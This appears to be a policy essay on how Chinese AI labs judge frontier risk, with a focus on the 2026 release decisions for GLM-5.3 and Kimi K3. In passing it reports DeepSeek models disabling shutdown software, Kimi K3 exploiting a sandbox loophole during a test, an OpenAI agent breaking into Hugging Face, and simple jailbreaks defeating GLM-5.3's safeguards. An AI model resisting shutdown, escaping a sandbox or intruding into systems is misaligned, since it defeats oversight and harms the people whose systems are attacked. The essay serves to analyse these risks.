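Interviews suggest a sharper difference over whether AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism there. One said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". These reports are second-hand. Several European researchers were also sceptical, so Silicon Valley may be the exception.

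Whether such scepticism reflects independent judgment depends on the reasons for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry more, or because worried people are more likely to study it. A Chinese researcher's scepticism adds information if they have read the American arguments and found a flaw in them, but not if they have never considered them.

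Candid answers may also be hard to get. *Mandate of AI* describes its author's visit to Chinese AI researchers with a group of Westerners. The researchers kept expressing the same modest hope, that AI would replace them. The author took this as caution in front of foreigners who might write down what they heard.

### What founders have said

Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, ahead of maximum profit. Liang also said DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on a transcript of a private meeting. Fan and Li (2026) described remarks on US-Chinese competition that went viral that July only as "widely attributed" to Liang, so the exact words deserve little weight.

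In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have recently discussed AGI in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, sees a consensus emerging with the leaders of American labs. Xiao's account fits the DeepSeek paper on untrustworthy agents that Liang co-authored, but fits less well with DeepSeek's published record on testing.

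Spending is better evidence of a lab's beliefs than speeches are. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes a "billion-dollar" bet by Z.ai on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Z.ai is unlikely to spend that much to please foreign readers. Interpretability could also make its judgments more independent, because researchers who look inside a Chinese model may find something that American tests of its behaviour would miss. But Anthropic works on interpretability too, and Z.ai could copy its methods as easily as it could copy a benchmark.

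Some warnings from labs concern AI's effects on jobs and society rather than frontier risk. At the World Internet Conference in 2025, a DeepSeek researcher named Chen predicted that AI could take over most human work within ten to twenty years and was pessimistic about the effect on society, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. Someone could fully accept this forecast without thinking to test whether a model would help with a pathogen.

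The founders' statements reported here show that at least some Chinese founders take very advanced AI seriously, which some Western observers used to doubt. None of the statements gives a probability of disaster or a level of danger at which the company would stop, or shows how founders would weigh a bad test result against a launch date.

Chinese labs also influence one another. In January 2026, Tang convened a meeting on AGI that brought together three of the four best-known Chinese developers of open models, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. The fourth, DeepSeek, did not attend. If labs exchange views on risk at such meetings, their errors could become more alike, even where they all differ from American labs.

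### Scientific dialogues

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have discussed severe risks at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that produced the March 2024 Beijing agreement on self-replication. Xiao doesn't say whether staff from Chinese frontier labs have signed the series' statements. It would be useful to know, because a signature from someone who approves releases would reveal more about a lab than a professor's would.

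Such meetings can spread a belief as well as test it. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese scientists' participation in international forums helped to shape the safety debate at home. So did a 2023 statement in which leading Western executives and researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In spring 2026, three American policy researchers travelled to China to discuss loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they write that they "made the American case" on the risk and listened to their counterparts. If a Chinese expert became more worried after such a visit, we couldn't count that as independent confirmation of the American view.

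The participants don't have to reach the same estimate, though. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international document, acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Researchers can agree to investigate a danger because they don't know how large it is.

Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and wants them to be able to talk without fearing for their future travel or their employers' reputations. Distrust also limits which tools staff can use. Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude from internal use after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in it. Alibaba's staff now have less direct experience of a leading American model, which could make their judgments more independent but less well informed.

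Keeping researchers apart to preserve independence would be a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment argued in July 2026 that contact can make systems in both countries safer and help each side learn which precautions the other takes. Labs can get most of that benefit without losing their independence if they test first and compare results afterwards.

### Xu's argument for speeding up

Even researchers with the same beliefs may judge risk differently if they work with different models. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced models. In September 2026 a reporter asked its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, about American calls to slow AI development. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), Xu replied that American providers have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their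 models are, and that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers can't. He said Chinese developers may therefore need to speed up until they can "feel the risks" too, while balancing development against risk.

Huawei later released a fuller version of Xu's remarks. In it he said that most Chinese models are open, which makes their progress relatively easy to follow, and that Chinese developers might come to feel as the Americans do once they reach the same level, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026).

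Xu has a point about abilities that only the strongest models have. American labs have watched their models carry out cyberattacks that no Chinese model could complete at the time. Researchers who have seen this happen have evidence which researchers with weaker models lack.

But weaker models, such as Alibaba's ROME agent and the DeepSeek models that disabled shutdown software, already show other dangers. Thorbecke adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sealed-off environment during a cybersecurity test by an American company, Frontier Security. To notice such behaviour, Chinese developers only need to test the models they already have.

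Xu proposes that Chinese labs wait for their own evidence before they share the Americans' alarm. That would make their judgment more independent, but it is dangerous because they would have to build the hazardous model first. Xu also speaks for Huawei, a hardware supplier rather than a frontier lab, and Huawei gains when Chinese companies train more models. However, Xu said the same day that Huawei couldn't meet existing demand, which weakens the case for a commercial motive.

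### What a fast follower learns

Other Chinese experts draw a calmer conclusion from the same gap. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that several told him it was reasonable to expect Americans to encounter any extraordinary danger first. He writes that people in Silicon Valley commonly estimate China is about six months behind. Chinese officials may believe this lag gives them time to see trouble coming and respond, perhaps by requiring a specific safeguard instead of stopping all open releases.

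This strategy can work when the leader finds a danger and reports it promptly. If Chinese labs are six months behind and an American lab publishes a finding after two months, they have four months to prepare, but if it waits six months, they get no warning. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, which should make watching American labs more useful. Chinese officials' warnings that month already drew on American incidents.

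A Chinese lab that only learns from American labs will miss the dangers they miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs discover and publish 80 per cent of the serious dangers in a new generation of models. The Chinese lab will avoid those but not the other 20 per cent, and when it calls a model safe, it gives American labs no new information. If it also runs tests that catch half of what the Americans missed, both will miss only 10 per cent of the dangers.

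A lab that only watches other labs may have no evidence of its own, whereas someone in an information cascade has evidence but ignores it. Such a lab would have nothing to publish until it ran some tests.

A lab that follows others can also be the first to face a danger if it takes a different approach. Chinese labs release the weights of powerful models, while American labs mostly keep theirs private, so the first serious misuse of a downloaded model could well involve a Chinese one. American experience with closed services would give little warning of that. Xiao mentions a case in which help went from China to America, when an open model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

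### The September 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for the world to slow, or "pace", the development of frontier AI. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made similar calls the same weekend. Because three American rivals publicly agreed about a danger, Chinese labs had an unusually clear signal to follow or reject.

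Amodei's AI slowdown plan came with demands that China was bound to resent. He wrote in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Yet he accepted that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation.

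The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered two days later. He grouped fearmongering with "confrontation and vicious competition" as obstacles to good governance and called for open and inclusive development of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* went further, describing the essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

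Both replies are mainly about Amodei's motives and the restrictions on China, and neither discusses whether agents could take over the internet. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the Chinese objection more constructively, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power.

The reception of Amodei's previous essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests that the restrictions mattered a great deal. That essay, published in January, also warned about AI and the Chinese government. One popular Chinese technology account called Amodei "gentle and elegant", and only 18 per cent of the Chinese sources on the essay mentioned competition between the two countries. The comparison is imperfect, because technology writers dominated the coverage in January while officials and state newspapers led the response in September.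 Still, Chinese audiences had taken a similar warning seriously when editors removed the hostile parts.

Even state media published a case for slowing down. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), headlined "Better slow than sorry", carried an interview with Yi Zeng, the Beijing professor who later helped grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute. Zeng argued that safety should come first in developing superintelligence. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was therefore wrong to say in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom. Huang opposed calls to slow down, and Nvidia profits when labs buy more chips.

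DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear to have answered Amodei publicly. A Chinese company would take a political risk by endorsing an essay that the foreign ministry had just attacked, so these companies could agree with him, disagree or be indifferent. If they stayed silent because of the ministry's reply, they deferred to Beijing publicly, whatever they privately believed.

Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for a collective slowdown, and President Trump dismissed the idea the next day, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". There is little sign that the Chinese labs deferred to the American labs. But the episode is a weak test of deference, because a Chinese lab that copied what the Americans did, rather than what they recommended, would have carried on as before.

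The Chinese government itself warned of a "self-accelerating trend" the same month, so the dispute seems to be more about what to do, and who would lose from it, than about whether the danger exists.

### Self-improvement under other names

Both Xu and the fast followers assume that Americans will reach the new dangers first. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives a reason to doubt this for one of the most important dangers, recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code and does the research for its own successor, speeding up each new round. American labs often expect to reach AGI this way. Qian argues that Chinese labs are doing some of the same things, but that outsiders overlook them because the labs seldom use the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

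In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and presented it as agent research that served the government's plans for AI adoption. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement.

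Chinese scientists and executives also tend to imagine a different self-improvement loop, one that runs through the physical world. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, described an AI that perceives the physical world, acts on it through "hands and feet", and learns from the results. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that an AI can't improve itself indefinitely on a fixed stock of human writing and needs feedback from the physical world. A loop that includes robots would be slower than one made only of software. Qian thinks this vision reflects real conviction, but also China's strength in manufacturing and its shortage of chips.

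Qian's examples don't show that Chinese labs are level with American ones. A system can generate 100 network designs, none much better than existing ones, and AI-written code may be routine. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, gives a different impression in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, where he describes Chinese developers as less focused on self-improvement. Qian also accepts part of Xu's premise. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as saying that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster.

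These positions are compatible, because American labs may be ahead in general while some Chinese teams are further along than their public language suggests. Qian's evidence is enough to establish the second point. That point weakens the case for relying on American warnings, since a Chinese team with an unusual training loop could meet a problem that no American lab has seen. For instance, an AI that learns through a robot's body might find ways to earn its reward that would never come up in a coding task.

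Different vocabulary could also keep a lab from recognising a warning that applies to it. A Chinese team that thinks of its work as agent research may read an American report about recursive self-improvement and not realise that it describes the team's own system. American labs could likewise ignore a Chinese finding about "closed loops" that applies to their own systems.

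## What decisions to release models show about risk judgments

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights 14 days later. Z.ai said it was waiting because the model was good at hacking, whereas Moonshot was following a release schedule and uploaded the weights a day early, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The similar delays therefore don't show that the two labs were equally cautious. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

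A lab's decision to release a model depends on its commercial needs, what its government allows, how dangerous it thinks the model is, and how much danger it will accept. The release alone doesn't show which of these was decisive. A release decision is more informative when the lab explains its reasons or treats two of its own models differently. Z.ai did both in the summer of 2026.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

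GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released openly in June. All the improvement came from further training, mostly reinforcement learning in simulated work environments. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during this training.

The surprise was only partial. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, what Z.ai hadn't intended was for the model to improve so much at exploiting those flaws. Z.ai's own figures show the difference:

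| Model | CyberGym (finding flaws) | ExploitBench (exploiting them) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |

The ExploitBench score, which more than doubled in one version, is a much better reason to pause for checks than the CyberGym score. News reports led with CyberGym because the score was slightly higher than that of Mythos, Anthropic's restricted hacking model. But it doesn't explain the delay well, because DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 83.3 per cent on the same test and GLM-5.2 wasn't far behind.

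Z.ai said it would spend the two weeks completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai also said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to refuse malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

As with DeepSeek's filters, most of these protections don't come with the downloaded weights. When it announced the model, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the published weights.

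Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only for companies that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That rule covers the largest cloud companies, which could reach many users but also compete with Z.ai for customers. It does not cover small criminal groups, which would ignore the licence anyway.

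### How Anthropic treated Mythos

Anthropic had faced a similar decision with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April but withheld from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It warned that Mythos could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same ability soon, so it gave defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 150 organisations received the preview and used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

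On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with guardrails against use in cybersecurity and other risky areas, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reported. It released Mythos 5, the version without those guardrails, only to vetted organisations.

| | Mythos | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Building complete attacks without human help | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
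| Who got it first | About 150 organisations | Selected security partners |
| Time before a public release | Nine weeks, for a version with cyber guardrails | Two weeks, for the full weights |
| Model without the developer's controls | Vetted organisations only | Anyone |

The two labs described nearly the same danger and began in much the same way, but they differed over what should happen after the first group of defenders had used the model. Anthropic kept the dangerous version closed, while Z.ai argued that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control advanced tools for defence. Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to its models. It said its GLM models had by then found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

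Z.ai's argument has some support. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the guardrails on leading American models stopped them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. But software maintainers also need time to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it, and two weeks is very short for that.

### What outsiders found afterwards

On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, calling it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimating that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models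 with their safeguards on. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open models, but the security research firm Irregular found much the same weakness. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a somewhat different assessment.

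Z.ai's ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent is also close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in its July report on GLM-5.2. The two groups ran the test separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model Z.ai released to everybody in August is about as good at exploiting software as the one Anthropic restricted in April.

It is harder to tell what Z.ai learned in its two weeks of testing, because the model card gives scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the safety evaluation. Z.ai may have missed how easily people could get around the refusals, or it may have known and released the model anyway. The second seems more likely, because Anthropic's techniques were simple and a team that spent two weeks on safeguards would probably have tried something similar. If so, Z.ai and Anthropic mostly agreed about what the model could do but disagreed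 about how much risk to accept.

### Whether Z.ai copied a precedent

Z.ai clearly took some of its response from Anthropic. It promised to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process", which Baptista and Chen thought echoed the language of Project Glasswing. The early partners and the help for open-source maintainers also closely resemble parts of Anthropic's programme. Wagner called Z.ai's plan a kind of "'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics", in which openness is an advantage.

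Yet Z.ai had openly released an earlier model, GLM-5.2, in June without a comparable delay, about ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. GLM-5.2 carried some risk, since two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If Z.ai had only been copying Anthropic, it would probably have delayed that model too. It changed course only after its own tests showed a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

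Other things changed between June and August, so this isn't a clean experiment. The break-in at Hugging Face made the danger more vivid. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The delay also had little downside, and warning that a model hacks nearly as well as Mythos is a good way to advertise it.

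Z.ai probably combined its own judgment with Anthropic's example. It found the problem through its own training and tests and borrowed a way of responding from Anthropic, but rejected Anthropic's view that the most dangerous version should stay closed. The most useful finding for an American lab is that further training on an unchanged base model sharply increased its ability to exploit software, faster than Z.ai expected. Another lab could check whether its own further training has the same effect. The delay is much less useful to other labs because Z.ai published no evidence from it.

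The delay could also have only a limited effect, because GLM-5.2 was already public. A well-equipped group could have tried to train similar skills into that model without waiting for GLM-5.3.

### Kimi K3 and Qwen

Moonshot's decision on Kimi K3 is harder to interpret. The joint American and British assessment found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but that it was much worse than GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws. The Wire China gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times that of GLM-5.3, so fewer people could afford to run it. Moonshot might have considered all this and decided that the risk was acceptable. It might equally have been thinking about publicity. Within a day of its announcement, K3 had overtaken Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so.

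Alibaba's release decisions follow its business interests more closely than any obvious measure of danger. In early 2026 it offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service. It published the weights of its top models again with Qwen 3.8, then kept Qwen4-Max private in the autumn. If rising danger had driven these choices, we would expect Alibaba to have published the weights of the strongest 3.6 model and withheld those of the later 3.8 models, but it did the reverse.

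Webster thinks business reasons best explain Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen 3.6 closed. Alibaba is a huge cloud provider, so it can serve many users itself and sell them other services. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Nothing in their account suggests that the dispute was about safety.

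ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, which is further evidence that Chinese labs don't all favor openness. American labs also have business reasons for keeping models closed. Webster notes that they keep even their older, weaker models closed, which is hard to explain by fear of misuse. A closed model from OpenAI is therefore no better evidence of caution than a closed model from Alibaba, unless the company explains what it was worried about.

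### Why open weights pay

A start-up with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets it reach those users through outside companies that host the model with their own computing power. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

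A lab that publishes its weights can also earn money from the companies that host the model. Moonshot asked outside providers for a share of their revenue, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.8. These requests weaken the idea that publishing weights means giving a model away.

Foreign customers' distrust is another reason to release model weights. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who leads its product strategy, said DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous through an open model and still earn some money from paid access. Li added that American customers wouldn't accept a Chinese company's online service. They can, however, run downloaded weights on their own machines without sending data to China.

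Open releases also help the state's industrial plans, because Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to a model whose weights they have. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so any gain in efficiency is valuable.

A lab could release its models for any of these reasons without thinking the models are safe. The reasons raise the benefit of releasing, and a lab with more to gain may accept a higher risk.

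Cheung and Wang also report a rare argument about risk from inside a Chinese lab. A senior engineer at Z.ai told them in July that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to use them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, the only country with enough, already has stronger models.

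The argument is reasonable, but it covers only the danger to China from a hostile state. A criminal gang attacking a hospital needs far less computing power than an army. Hugging Face later recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, and developers had posted 37 compressed versions, which need less memory to run. One engineer's view may not be the company's, and Z.ai became more careful a month later. Still, the argument shows how two labs could agree about a model's abilities but estimate its danger differently because they are thinking of different victims.

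### What Beijing allows

The Chinese government could have stopped the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Webster infers that officials didn't see any of these releases as an unacceptable risk. That is a fair inference about what officials tolerated, though they may not have examined each model. Webster also writes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control.

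Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this. Running a top model takes expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to reach a large audience in China would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration involving a pathogen seems more likely to change it. Even then, officials may tolerate more than outsiders expect, because China already considers itself very exposed to American hackers and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model.

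Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. Cheung and Wang, who wrote their analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026:

| Kind of open-source technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Register it with the regulator |
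| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and export controls |
| Core to national security | No open release, or only a tightly limited one |

Another scholar, Huang Li, would go further and ban the release of any weights that people could use to make biological or chemical weapons or to find system vulnerabilities. Read literally, Huang's rule would have blocked GLM-5.3 and probably Kimi K3.

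Part of this idea appeared in export controls on 23 AI technologies that China's commerce ministry proposed on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers putting models that contain restricted technology on servers abroad, but not access through websites, apps and other online services. The ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

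These are close to the dangers Anthropic named in April, and AsiaOne reports that Mythos had worried Beijing. So the ministry is reacting at least partly to an American model. The ministry also wants to protect technology it considers vital in the rivalry with Washington, and the same document covers gene therapies and solar power.

The draft may not restrain open releases much. It exempts technology that is already public, which would include GLM-5.3, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Companies had to start registering certain transfers on 16 October, before the rules were final. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Six days is too short to test a frontier model thoroughly, so the registration looks more like a way to record what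 companies export than to check whether it is safe.

Even so, a Chinese open release is now weaker evidence of the lab's own judgment than it was in July, because the state has a formal step at which it could object. The American government has also intervened. Anthropic had to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and restored it from 1 July only after the government agreed (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). The gap in access therefore did not reflect Anthropic's own judgment.

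### Whether Chinese norms are weaker

Z.ai spent two weeks on a danger that Anthropic was still restricting after four months, then published GLM-5.3, whose safeguards failed against simple attacks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly although the model would attempt cyberattacks. Chinese labs rarely publish safety results, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have no public framework for when they would stop. This record could suggest that Chinese labs simply have lower standards, but that may not be the full explanation.

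A Chinese lab that looked to the leading American labs for a firm rule about stopping would no longer find one. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that these labs had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI also made its specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

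This reply doesn't justify the release of GLM-5.3. A company that drops a promise to pause may still keep dangerous abilities behind controls, which it can tighten later, but Z.ai can't tighten controls on a copy that someone has downloaded. On open models that can hack, the leading Chinese labs therefore accept more risk than Anthropic and OpenAI.

That may not come from weaker norms, since an American start-up with few chips and distrustful foreign customers might well make the same choice. Z.ai also claims that openness reduces harm by helping defenders, so it could care about cyberattacks as much as Anthropic does and still publish the weights. But Z.ai has not shown that defenders gain more from GLM-5.3 than attackers do, which weakens its claim. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells closed models, warned that open models with such skills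 would probably speed up cyber threats.

Z.ai's delay is evidence against a fixed Chinese norm. The company released GLM-5.2 without a delay, but two months later it accepted that a model's hacking ability could be a reason to wait. Wagner took this as a sign that Chinese developers are managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way.

### Thresholds that depend on a rival

Conditional pledges to pause create a link between labs that has nothing to do with how they estimate danger. Let D be the harm a lab expects from releasing a model if nobody else offers anything similar. Let q be the chance that attackers will soon get the same abilities elsewhere. The harm the lab adds by releasing is roughly

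added harm = D × (1 − q).

Imagine that an American and a Chinese lab have each independently estimated D at 4, in arbitrary units, and that neither will release a model that adds more than 2 units of harm, so each holds back as long as it thinks q is below one half. If each puts q at 0.2, the added harm is 3.2 and neither releases. Then the Chinese lab comes to believe a rumour that its rival is about to launch, and it raises its estimate of q to 0.7. The added harm falls to 1.2, so it releases. The American lab then sees that attackers already have the ability and releases as well, although neither lab has changed its estimate of D.

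Each lab's threshold for D is in effect 2/(1 − q), which rises from 2.5 to 6.7 as q rises from 0.2 to 0.7. An outsider who saw both labs release models within a week of each other might think they had made the same mistake about the danger, or that one had copied the other's estimate.

Labs can also use the formula as an excuse to release. A lab that wants to release has a strong incentive to believe that somebody else will do so first, and it rarely has to prove it. Two labs that would both prefer to wait can each release because they expect the other to. The formula also leaves out timing. Even if a rival will release the same ability in six months, releasing it today gives attackers six extra months to use it.

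Similar reasoning appears in both China and the United States. The engineer at Z.ai thought releasing open weights changed little, partly because the United States already had better models. In Washington, Chinese progress is now part of the debate over how tightly to restrict American models. One security researcher told Axios that, as Chinese models improve, restricting access to the best American systems could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks.

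One lab's caution can also encourage another to release. AsiaOne reports that Mythos prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from most defenders created demand for an open alternative, and Z.ai used the restriction as an argument for publishing GLM-5.3. Anthropic's decision may have made Z.ai's release more attractive even though the two labs agreed about the danger.

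Restricting access to a model also becomes less useful as rivals catch up. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A closed lab's restrictions can protect defenders for about as long as that gap. With GLM-5.3 public, Anthropic could reasonably loosen its controls on an equally capable model while remaining just as worried about cyberattacks.
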